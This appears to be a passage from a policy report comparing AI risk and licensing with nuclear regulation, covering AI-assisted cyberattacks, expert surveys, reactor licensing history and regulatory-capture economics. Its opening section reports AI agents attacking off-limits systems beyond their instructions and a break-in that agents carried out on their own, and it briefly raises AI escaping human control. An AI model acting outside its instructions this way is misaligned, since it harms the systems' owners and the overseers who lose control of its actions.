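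The highest individual score still went to someone working without AI. When Yu and colleagues let the agent work alone, it scored 76, more than the average for people using AI, but it never got into the internal network. This suggests a capable human adds something, at least with the inexpensive DeepSeek model used in the study.

People with AI also attacked far more off-limits systems. Fifteen of the 20 attacked at least one, compared with two of the 20 without AI, and four people made most of the 505 attempts. So an agent can exceed its instructions even when a person is supervising it.

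Such trials take months to run and publish, and AI improves in the meantime. AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured in the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection. At that rate, the task length would have grown about fivefold between the end of RAND's trial and December 2026.

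On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it did so because two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

### Attacks in 2026

Trials measure what people could do with AI. In most known real-world incidents, criminals or spies used it deliberately. One exception is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out on their own.

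On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently by combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was "new or novel", so organisations that had followed ordinary security advice were much safer than those that hadn't.

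The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI says a tool called ARTEX shows a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, and attackers began to misuse it within weeks of its release in July. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

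ARTEX is also a small example of irreversible spread. ThreatRoundup reports that the tool disappeared from GitHub, the site that hosted it, on 8 October. In a later count, 8,427 installations were visible on the internet, and about 90 percent of them had first appeared after that date. Some belong to security researchers rather than attackers, but the removal didn't stop people from getting the tool.

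These warnings are good evidence that attackers use AI, but poor evidence of how much harm it adds. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and none of the warnings describes anything like the deaths from the atomic bombings of 1945. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and even when they can, they don't know whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

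Incident reports also lag behind events. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen software makers fixing far more flaws but no matching rise in attackers exploiting them. The two statements describe slightly different things, but they suggest that two months of attacks can pass before officials recognise a trend.

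A clean record is even weaker evidence about rare disasters. If AI had carried a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out, there would still have been a 96 percent chance of seeing none. Likewise, eighty years without a nuclear war don't prove that one is impossible. Officials have to rely partly on forecasts, such as the NCSC's warning in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

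### What AI researchers expect

The most recent large survey of AI researchers on extinction seems to be one from 2023, with 2,778 participants. Some were asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

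Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or interested in it. Such self-selection can make a large difference. At a Harvard event, organisers put almost the same question to an audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the survey's figure.

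*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it.

The 2023 question also combines human extinction with a permanent loss of human power, sets no deadline and doesn't ask how the disaster would happen. Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting pandemics or wars. The answers are a reason to take the risk seriously, as is the one-sentence statement on extinction that many researchers signed the same year, but nobody should treat 5 percent as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation. Like the bets at Los Alamos, the answers came from well-informed people who disagreed enormously about something that had never happened.

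### A weapon, an amplifier or an ordinary hazard

| Source of harm | Scale so far | Speed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | About 110,000 to 210,000 deaths from two bombs | Seconds for the blast, weeks for radiation sickness | Nearly certain if it explodes over a city |
| Biological attack with AI's help | No known case | Probably weeks or months | Low for novices, largely untested for trained groups |
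| Cyberattack with AI's help | Stolen data and breached systems, with no reliable total | Often hours or days | Depends on the target's defences, but repeated attempts are cheap |
| AI acting outside its instructions | Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face | Hours or days | Unknown |

Most of this evidence suggests that AI is better described as something that makes other weapons more dangerous than as a weapon itself. In biology, AI adds knowledge to whatever skill, equipment and intent a person already has. It also can't supply fissile material, which is probably why critics of the nuclear comparison find it odd to worry about AI and bombs in the same way.

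When AI makes a type of attack more frequent, the added harm depends on how often that attack already happens and how much damage it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 10,000 successful cyberattacks a year and that novices succeed in a major biological attack once a century. If AI made each 1.4 times as frequent, there would be 4,000 more cyberattacks a year, and a biological attack about every 71 years instead of every 100. People would notice the extra cyberattacks almost immediately but might never detect the change in biological risk, even though one engineered pandemic could do more harm than all the cyberattacks combined.

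Hacking agents come closest to being weapons themselves, because they carry out most of an attack after a person has picked the target. But the same ability helps defenders fix the flaws that attackers exploit, and cities have no comparable defence against a nuclear bomb. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster.

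So far, the cyberattacks look like the harm that ordinary dangerous technologies do, which is frequent but limited. Governments usually manage such technologies by investigating accidents and tightening the rules afterwards, as they did with aircraft. That works only while each accident is small enough to learn from. It would work badly for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control, and we have the least evidence about those cases.

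If AI mainly amplifies what human attackers can do, governments can also restrict what attackers need and protect what they target. They can require companies that make DNA to screen orders, and hospitals and power companies to fix known software weaknesses. Neither rule would keep a new AI company out of the market. These measures would do much less against a capable AI acting on its own, so the case for licensing frontier developers depends more on that danger than on what chatbots have taught novices so far.

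## What regulation did to competition in the nuclear industry

The United States has licensed private nuclear reactors since the 1950s, so its nuclear industry offers evidence on whether strict licensing protects established companies. Licensing began as a way to let private companies in. Fourteen American companies tried to become suppliers of power reactors in the early years, and ten of them dropped out before the rules became strict. Only two established vendors were left by 2017, but strict licensing can't explain most of that decline.

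### From state monopoly to private licences

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the federal government could own fissile material. Information about atomic energy was secret unless officials declassified it, and nobody could patent an invention in the field. No company could build a commercial power reactor.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, published by the NRC, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute this mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, since the country had no urgent need for more electricity. The new Act let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC issued a construction permit once it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run safely, and a licence to load fuel and operate once the finished plant met the AEC's safety requirements.

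Regulation therefore replaced a monopoly and increased competition. AI starts from the opposite position, because private companies already build frontier models without a licence. The American nuclear industry was never an open market, so its history can't show what happens when a government adds licensing to one.

The early licensing system was also lenient, since Congress had told the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, and one explained that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor started up in 1963 and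 suffered a core meltdown three years later, according to Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history of the industry for the US Department of Energy. Lenient licensing helped a new design enter the market, but it also allowed a reactor that the advisers had been right to worry about.

Licences alone weren't enough to attract companies. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and a bad accident could cost far more. General Electric (GE) told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. A Westinghouse vice president testified that the company couldn't risk its financial stability for "a relatively small project". Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped a plant owner's liability.

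Estimates of what this protection was worth vary widely. Gillespie and colleagues use the lowest to calculate a total of about $14 billion up to 2005, slightly more than the AEC's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Another estimate is $233 billion for the years to 1990 alone. The cap was open to newcomers too, but it was probably worth most to large companies with other businesses to lose, because bankruptcy already limits what a small company would have to pay.

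Until 1964 the government owned the fuel and lent it to the companies. Congress then let utilities own their fuel by removing the rule that gave the United States title to all such material, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Uranium enrichment remained a government business for decades more.

The last major change came in 1974, when Congress split up the AEC and gave its safety work to a new independent regulator, the NRC. By the end of 1975, utilities had ordered every commercial reactor that was operating in the United States in 2016. The NRC can't have caused the industry's concentration, because the industry was already concentrated when the agency opened.

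### Fourteen hopefuls and four sellers

Six of the fourteen companies that hoped to supply reactors never got beyond proposing a design. Another four worked on experimental or demonstration plants but sold nothing commercially. The four that succeeded were GE, Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering.

Gillespie and colleagues date most of this narrowing to before 1963, when the AEC was subsidising reactors and trying hard to find people to build them. Technology seems to have mattered more than licensing. Reactors cooled by ordinary water worked fairly well in the AEC's experiments, while demonstration plants that used liquid sodium or organic liquids had delays and equipment failures. The AEC then concentrated its research money on water-cooled designs, which helped the companies that already made them. Some of those companies had learned the business as government contractors.

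GE and Westinghouse then pulled ahead by selling at a loss. In 1963 GE offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies built 14 plants on these terms. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Walker and Wellock. Other companies couldn't afford to compete on price. Reactors by GE and Westinghouse still supplied about 80 percent of American nuclear capacity in 2016. Large AI companies could use the same tactic today without help from a regulator.

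Meanwhile, the number of buyers grew quickly. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. About 45 utilities, many with no nuclear experience, had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek started running in 1969. Each plant needed a licence, and the AEC's caseload rose by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by only half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition, but utilities kept applying.

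American orders for new reactors stopped in the mid-1970s, and the shortage of orders eventually reduced the number of suppliers. The Swiss-Swedish group ABB bought Combustion Engineering in 1990, and the French company Framatome absorbed Babcock & Wilcox's nuclear fuel and services business in 1992. Westinghouse passed to British and then Japanese owners. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Westinghouse and GE were the only established American vendors by 2017, and they made their money mainly by supplying fuel and engineering services to existing plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Market Competition in the Nuclear Industry* (2008) attributes the mergers and exits since the 1980s mainly to low demand.

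The agency measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. A score above 1,800 is a common warning sign. Vendors of the world's large reactors, including those under construction, scored 1,666. For the 27 reactors whose designs American utilities had provisionally chosen by early 2008, the score was 3,196, because Westinghouse had 12 of them and only three other vendors had any. The world figure overstates the choice most customers had, because some vendors dominate their home markets.

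The OECD agency did find that licensing reduces competition in one respect. A vendor has to adapt its design to each country's rules, and often has to get it approved, before it can be sure of any orders. Several vendors will take that risk in a large market, but some won't in a small one, so utilities there have fewer designs to choose from. Utilities also prefer designs that are already approved. The agency suggests that countries harmonise their rules, which would make entry cheaper without making reactors less safe.

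Strict controls can concentrate a market, but a market can become about as concentrated without them. The nuclear fuel business allows a rough comparison, because governments control some steps much more tightly than others. Enrichment is among the most concentrated steps, which the agency considers inevitable because governments trust only a few operators with a technology that can produce weapons uranium. The market for finished fuel assemblies is also among the most concentrated, but mostly for commercial reasons. Each assembly has to fit a particular reactor, and many utilities don't think the savings from changing supplier are worth the risk. Conversion, the chemical step before enrichment, was concentrated too, with only three main companies supplying the world market.

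### Why reactors became so expensive

Even if regulation didn't remove the early competitors, it may have made reactors so expensive that nobody wanted to enter the industry later. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC then ordered design changes even at plants already under construction. GE's reactors finished before the accident cost an average of $1,363 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those finished afterwards cost $5,971. Westinghouse's average rose from $1,454 to $4,094.

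Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because costs had been rising since the late 1960s. Of the studies Gillespie and colleagues discuss, the most detailed attempt to separate the causes is a 1986 study by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Construction time had the strongest link with cost. A plant that took 10 percent longer to build cost about 12 percent more per kilowatt.

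The EIA's figures also show why building larger reactors failed to save money. Doubling a reactor's size would have cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third if construction had taken no longer. But the larger reactor took about 66 percent longer to build. With that delay included, the estimates together imply a cost per kilowatt about 25 percent higher than the smaller reactor's.

None of the factors in the study measured regulation. The closest was the date when construction began. After allowing for size, construction time and the other factors, cost per kilowatt rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction began, which is enough to double it in eight years. Stricter rules are probably part of that trend, but so is anything else that changed from year to year. Stricter rules could also have lengthened construction, and the EIA's factors explained only about 30 percent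 of the differences in construction time. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the data can't show how much each cause of delay contributed.

Better data might not show whether the added costs came from regulation or from the decision to build bigger reactors, because reactor size influenced the rules. Larger reactors produce more heat after shutdown, and vendors hadn't enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. By 1967 the AEC had accepted that a melted core might break through the containment, so safety depended on emergency cooling. In tests on a miniature core in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The miniature was a poor imitation of a real reactor, but the AEC had good reason to tighten its rules.

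Weak demand is easier to identify. American electricity use grew by 7.4 percent a year in the decade before the 1973 oil embargo, but by an average of only 2.9 percent a year from 1975 to 2000. Utilities cancelled many of the plants they had ordered, including all nine ordered after 1975.

After 2000, the NRC simplified licensing by offering a single licence for construction and operation, and the Department of Energy backed two new reactors in Georgia with $8.3 billion of loan guarantees. At the peak of interest, the NRC was reviewing applications for 28 reactors. Utilities suspended or withdrew many of these applications after a recession and the arrival of cheap shale gas. By 2015, estimates put the cost of electricity from a new gas plant at half that of nuclear. Many applicants gave up even though licensing had become easier, which suggests that the licence wasn't their main problem.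 But reactors still had to meet the safety standards required for a licence, and those standards also affect construction costs.

### A competition test inside the licence

Congress saw early that licences might create monopolies. It worried more about electric utilities than about reactor makers. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), it feared that the high cost of nuclear plants would let large utilities monopolise them and harm smaller utilities. Section 105 of the 1954 Act therefore gave the Justice Department a role in licensing. In a speech published by the Department of Justice (1957), Attorney General Herbert Brownell said he wanted to foster competition in advance instead of suing companies after they had done the damage.

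For years this had little effect because of a loophole. The Act offered both a "commercial" licence and a "research and development" licence with much lighter regulation, as a 1979 court opinion on Justia explains. Utilities built large power plants under research licences, and a court ruled in 1969 that the AEC couldn't consider competition when it granted one. Congress closed the loophole in 1970 and strengthened the review, which then worked as follows:

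1. The regulator sent each application for a construction permit to the Attorney General, who had up to 180 days to give advice.
2. The regulator published the advice. If the Attorney General recommended a hearing, the Justice Department could take part in it.
3. The regulator decided whether the licence would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws".
4. If so, it weighed this against other public interests, such as the local need for power. It could then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions.

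The conditions were valuable to small utilities, but only because they were enforced. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, they required Mississippi Power & Light to carry other suppliers' electricity on its lines, sell them wholesale power and let them buy shares in the plant. NRC staff concluded in May 1980 that the company was breaking these conditions and still denying smaller suppliers a chance to compete. The company later changed its policies and nearly reached a settlement.

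The NRC's antitrust review ended in stages. In 1993 a court held that licence renewals didn't need one (Environmental Law Reporter, *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC*, 1993). In 1996 federal energy regulators ordered the owners of power lines to open them to competitors, and some utilities told the NRC that this had made its review obsolete (NRC, 1997). In 2000 the NRC stopped asking for antitrust information when an operating plant changed hands, because other agencies already reviewed such deals (NRC, 2000). The industry had pushed for this change, and FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's *Comments on Proposed Rule Clarifying NRC's Antitrust Review Authority* supported it on behalf of utilities that owned three nuclear plants.

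Congress abolished the antitrust review for applications filed from 8 August 2005. Conditions on existing licences remained, and *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions* (Hom and Pittiglio, 2007) set out how the NRC would enforce or amend them. The NRC can still suspend or revoke a licence if a court finds that the holder broke antitrust law in its licensed business.

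Large utilities were right that the new rules on power lines had dealt with much of the original problem, though they also had an obvious interest in ending the review. The more useful lesson for AI is that governments can use licences to increase competition. A government could, for example, license a cloud company to train frontier models on condition that it rents chips to rival developers on equal terms. Without the licence, competition authorities would usually have to wait for the company to break the law and then prove it in court.

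### What a reactor licence costs now

The best-documented recent case is NuScale, which designs small reactors. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work developing the information for its first application, which it completed in December 2016. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, after the planned 42 months. It issued the rule certifying the design in January 2023, just over six years after the application. According to Fortune (2023), this was the seventh design the United States had cleared and the first that wasn't a traditional large reactor.

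The $500 million overstates the cost of regulation, because NuScale would have had to do much of the engineering anyway, but it is still far more than most start-ups can raise. NuScale got through the process as a newcomer, but it needed a rich backer and a subsidy. Its majority investor was the engineering company Fluor, and it also received federal money, as World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports.

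NuScale's second approval was much easier to get. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025, after less than two years and at a lower cost than expected, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale's 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*. NuScale was then the only company with an approved small reactor design, and it advertised this. The cost of the first approval had been a barrier to NuScale, but it now helped protect NuScale from later entrants. Regulation had helped entrench a company that was itself a newcomer.

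After the approval, NuScale was still waiting for its first firm order, and Utility Dive notes that anyone who wanted to build the reactor would need further permits, which could take 30 months or more.

Since 2024 the government has been trying to make licensing faster and cheaper. The ADVANCE Act of that year lowered the hourly fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. Harrell (2026) testified to the House of Representatives that the NRC was rewriting dozens of rules that affect nearly every aspect of licensing.

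The proposals differ in how much they would help small companies. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) proposes reducing or abolishing application fees and funding the NRC from taxes. That would help applicants with little money, but it wouldn't reduce preparation costs like NuScale's. By contrast, a 2025 law lets applicants pay an extra fee for a faster environmental review, which mostly helps those who can afford it.

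Congress is also considering whether to drop compulsory hearings when nobody has objected. The hearings date from 1957, when Congress, angry about the Detroit reactor, added public hearings to the Price-Anderson Act. Harrell estimates that each hearing now delays approval by six months on average and costs the applicant millions of dollars (American Nuclear Society, *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation*). A House subcommittee approved a bill on these hearings and five other nuclear bills in July 2026, though Democrats made their support conditional on the NRC's independence (Daily Energy Insider, *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, 2026).

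It is too early to know whether the reforms have increased competition. Start-ups such as Oklo, Aalo Atomics and Valar Atomics are trying to enter the market, but demand for electricity is also rising again, so it will be hard to tell how much of any revival is due to the reforms.

### The same complaint between states

The charge that nuclear rules protect whoever is already ahead predates the licensing system. When the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, it was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Even if the United States had given up its bombs, its scientists would still have known how to make them, while Soviet scientists would not have.

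Zaidi and Dafoe, also cited in Hatz's review, give several other reasons for the plan's failure, including Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States, so a fairer plan might have failed too. But Boudreaux and colleagues draw the sensible lesson for AI that rivals won't accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The NPT did lock in a lead for five countries, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. It works like a licensing law that exempts every company already in business and refuses all others, however responsibly they behave. India called this discriminatory, refused to join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing one. The five promised to negotiate towards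 disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

The treaty has worked fairly well as a barrier to entry, since only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today. Most people think this is good, because more competition in nuclear weapons would make everyone less safe. The treaty clearly entrenched the original five, and many governments knowingly accepted that, including most of those it shut out.

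An agreement that let only today's leaders build frontier AI would be harder to defend than the NPT. A country without nuclear weapons gives up little that its citizens would otherwise use, and the NPT promises it access to peaceful nuclear technology. A country that agreed not to develop frontier AI might have to rely on a few foreign companies to sell it a technology that its whole economy depends on. According to Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a similar worry about any "club" of advanced states that controls AI. Guaranteed access at a fair price would answer part of the objection, but the excluded countries would have to trust the club to keep its promise, and the nuclear states' record on their promise to disarm is not encouraging.

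### What one industry can show about AI

The nuclear industry is a single case, and there is no unlicensed American nuclear industry to compare it with. It shows that dozens of companies can enter a licensed industry when they expect it to be profitable, as utilities did in the 1960s. It also shows that the first approval of a new design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and gives the company that holds it an advantage over later entrants. We can't tell from this case how large these effects would be in AI, though some differences between the industries suggest they would be larger.

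Nuclear power has many substitutes. A utility that thinks reactors are too expensive can build a gas plant instead and supply its customers with the same electricity. This limits how much a reactor vendor can gain from being one of the few with a licence. If a licensing law covered every frontier model, customers who wanted the best AI would have no legal alternative to a licensed model, so a licence would be worth much more.

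Weak demand was one of the main reasons reactor companies merged or left the industry, whereas demand for AI is growing fast. That growth should attract new companies even if licences are expensive, but it also makes it more profitable for existing companies to keep them out.

The most important difference may be the effect of delay. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a vendor has decades to earn back the cost of a 42-month review. A frontier model may be unremarkable within two years, so it would probably be obsolete before a review that long ended. If every company had to wait 42 months, those with approved models could keep selling them, while a newcomer would have nothing to sell. An AI regulator that wanted newcomers to survive would have to decide within weeks, which is faster than the NRC has ever approved a reactor design.

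## Why rules can favour large firms, and what studies of other industries found

The reactor business had too few customers to show how much licensing alone favours large companies. Economists have studied the question in many other industries and have several explanations for how a rule can help the companies it regulates. Some apply even when no company asked for the rule.

### Regulation that companies want

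George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually seeks the regulation that governs it, and that officials design and run that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit.

A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler thought established companies usually prefer protection to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His main example was the American limits on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with anyone who opened a new refinery.

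Some of his other examples involved licences in the strict sense. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Would-be truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. In both industries, officials decided who could enter the market. An AI regulator with that much discretion could also keep new firms out, but this would be harder if it had to approve any developer who passed a published test.

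Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits, especially on short freight routes, where trucks competed best. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, rail journeys were longer, and more of the roads had good surfaces.

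The first two results fit his theory, but the third is what one would expect from a government trying to protect its roads. For four-wheeled trucks, the three factors together explained about half of the variation between states. For six-wheeled trucks, they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was no longer statistically significant. This is decent evidence that private interests influenced the rules, but much weaker evidence that industries get the regulation they want "as a rule". An essay on ProMarket puts this overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

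People often credit Stigler with the idea of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase in the original article. He also thought that regulation can favour smaller companies. Under the limits on oil imports, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so his theory predicts that regulation will protect companies already in an industry, including small ones, from new entrants.

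Stigler added that some industries, such as domestic service, can't use the state this way because nobody could enforce the limits. Small AI models are probably similar, since thousands of people can train or adapt one. Training runs that need 100,000 chips are much easier to restrict, so his theory applies better to frontier models.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, began reviewing proposed federal rules in 1976. He expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some of their representatives feared he would get rid of those rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content too,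 since the laws were easy to administer.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies this to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how a coalition forms, but it isn't evidence of whether the Baptists are right. The details on which the two groups would disagree are more informative. People who fear dangerous models should want tests that today's leading companies might fail, while a company that wants protection from competition should prefer tests it has already passed.

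Yandle also made a less famous argument, which doesn't depend on lobbying. He thought that officials try to limit their mistakes, the work of enforcement and conflict with legislators, so they prefer simple rules that treat everyone alike. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have cleaned the air as much for far less money. An AI regulator might likewise give every developer the same long checklist because it is easy to defend, and small developers would find it hardest to complete.

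Protection may not last, either. Yandle observed that when technology changes, rules that once protected companies can hamper them. AI changes quickly, so a company that helped write a test for today's models might find the test a nuisance in three years.

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety is "a field with enormous potential" for capture, by which it means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. An expensive rule made in good faith would not count. The paper describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create and criticises several proposed remedies. It argues for caution but doesn't measure how often capture happens.

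Stigler's theory partly supports the warning, because a few AI companies with billions of dollars at stake can organise much more easily than millions of customers who would each pay slightly more. But those companies can use the same advantage to weaken or block safety rules, and many would probably gain more from having no test than from a test that burdened their rivals. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to watch closely how officials write a rule, but only sometimes to go without one.

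### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs", in which a company can profit from something that raises its own costs as long as it raises its rivals' costs by more. This can be cheaper than a price war, in which the larger company loses money on everything it sells.

A large company may need to win only a few customers from smaller rivals to recover the cost of a safety rule. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and spends $10 million a year complying with the rule. If the rule drives away enough small rivals to increase the company's sales by 0.1 percent, the company gains $50 million in revenue and $10 million in profit, which covers the cost of complying.

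A large company's support for a costly rule is therefore poor evidence that it is acting in the public interest. The support doesn't show that the company is trying to hold back competitors either, because $10 million is a small price for avoiding an accident that could turn the public against AI.

The strategy works only against rivals who can't easily pay. A leading AI company's closest competitors are other very large companies, and a rule that cost $10 million to follow would barely affect them. It would be harder on smaller challengers, and perhaps hardest on developers who give their weights away, since they have few sales to recover the money from. The company that wanted the rule might even lose sales if customers could legally switch to a foreign developer the law doesn't cover.

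### A fixed cost and an exemption

A fixed compliance cost is the same for every company, whatever its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each AI developer must spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork. The government then considers exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
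|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | None |
| $499 million | 2% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the $100 million company would pay 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company. The exemption removes this cost, but the largest company keeps its advantage over every company still covered. Companies just above the line now bear the heaviest burden, paying 100 times as large a share of revenue as the largest company does. They may also be the companies most able to challenge the largest one.

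The exemption also gives companies just below the line a reason to stop growing. A company with revenue of $499 million and a profit margin of 10 percent makes about $50 million a year. If it grows past $500 million, it has to pay the $10 million, and it won't make $50 million again until its revenue reaches about $600 million. It might stay below the line, split in two, or sell itself to a large company that already pays for compliance.

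How much this matters depends on how fast companies grow. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $499 million to $600 million in about three months, so it would have little reason to limit its growth to stay exempt. A company growing by 5 percent a year would need almost four years. Fast growth therefore makes exemptions less harmful in AI than they would be in a slower-growing industry, at least while the growth lasts.

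Governments could avoid the sudden jump by charging a fee in proportion to revenue and running the tests themselves. At 0.02 percent, the $100 million company would pay $20,000. The tests would cost just as much to run, so large companies or taxpayers would have to cover the rest. An exemption based on revenue also has a safety problem, since a company with rich investors and no customers could train a dangerous model and still be exempt.

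Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can bear, because many start-ups have little or none. Comparing the compliance cost with what the company must spend to enter the market is often more useful. If a training run costs at least $100 million, the $10 million compliance cost adds at most a tenth, which would seldom change the decision to go ahead. A small company that adapts an open-weight model for $50,000 could not survive the same cost. Which developers a rule covers can therefore matter more than how much it costs them.

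### Waiting for approval

If a company needs permission before it can sell a product, the wait may cost more than the paperwork. Stigler cites work by Robert Gerwig, who found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. Consumers probably paid much of the increase, but a company with no other income can't pass on the cost of waiting.

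A start-up that spends $5 million a month on staff and computers would spend $60 million during a one-year review, six times the fixed cost in the illustration. A large company would still have income from its existing models during the review.

Delay can also help followers. The company with the most capable model would usually be the first to face a new kind of test, while officials were still deciding what evidence to require. Later applicants could see what evidence officials had accepted. If the leader waited six months and the next company waited two, the leader would lose four months of its lead.

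Some rules help newcomers by making customers more willing to trust them. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) gives the example of hygiene rules for restaurants, which may make people more willing to try a small place they have never heard of. A hospital that now buys AI only from famous companies might consider an unknown one if its AI had passed the same government test as theirs. Theory alone can't show whether this effect outweighs that of fixed costs and delay.

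### After Europe's privacy law

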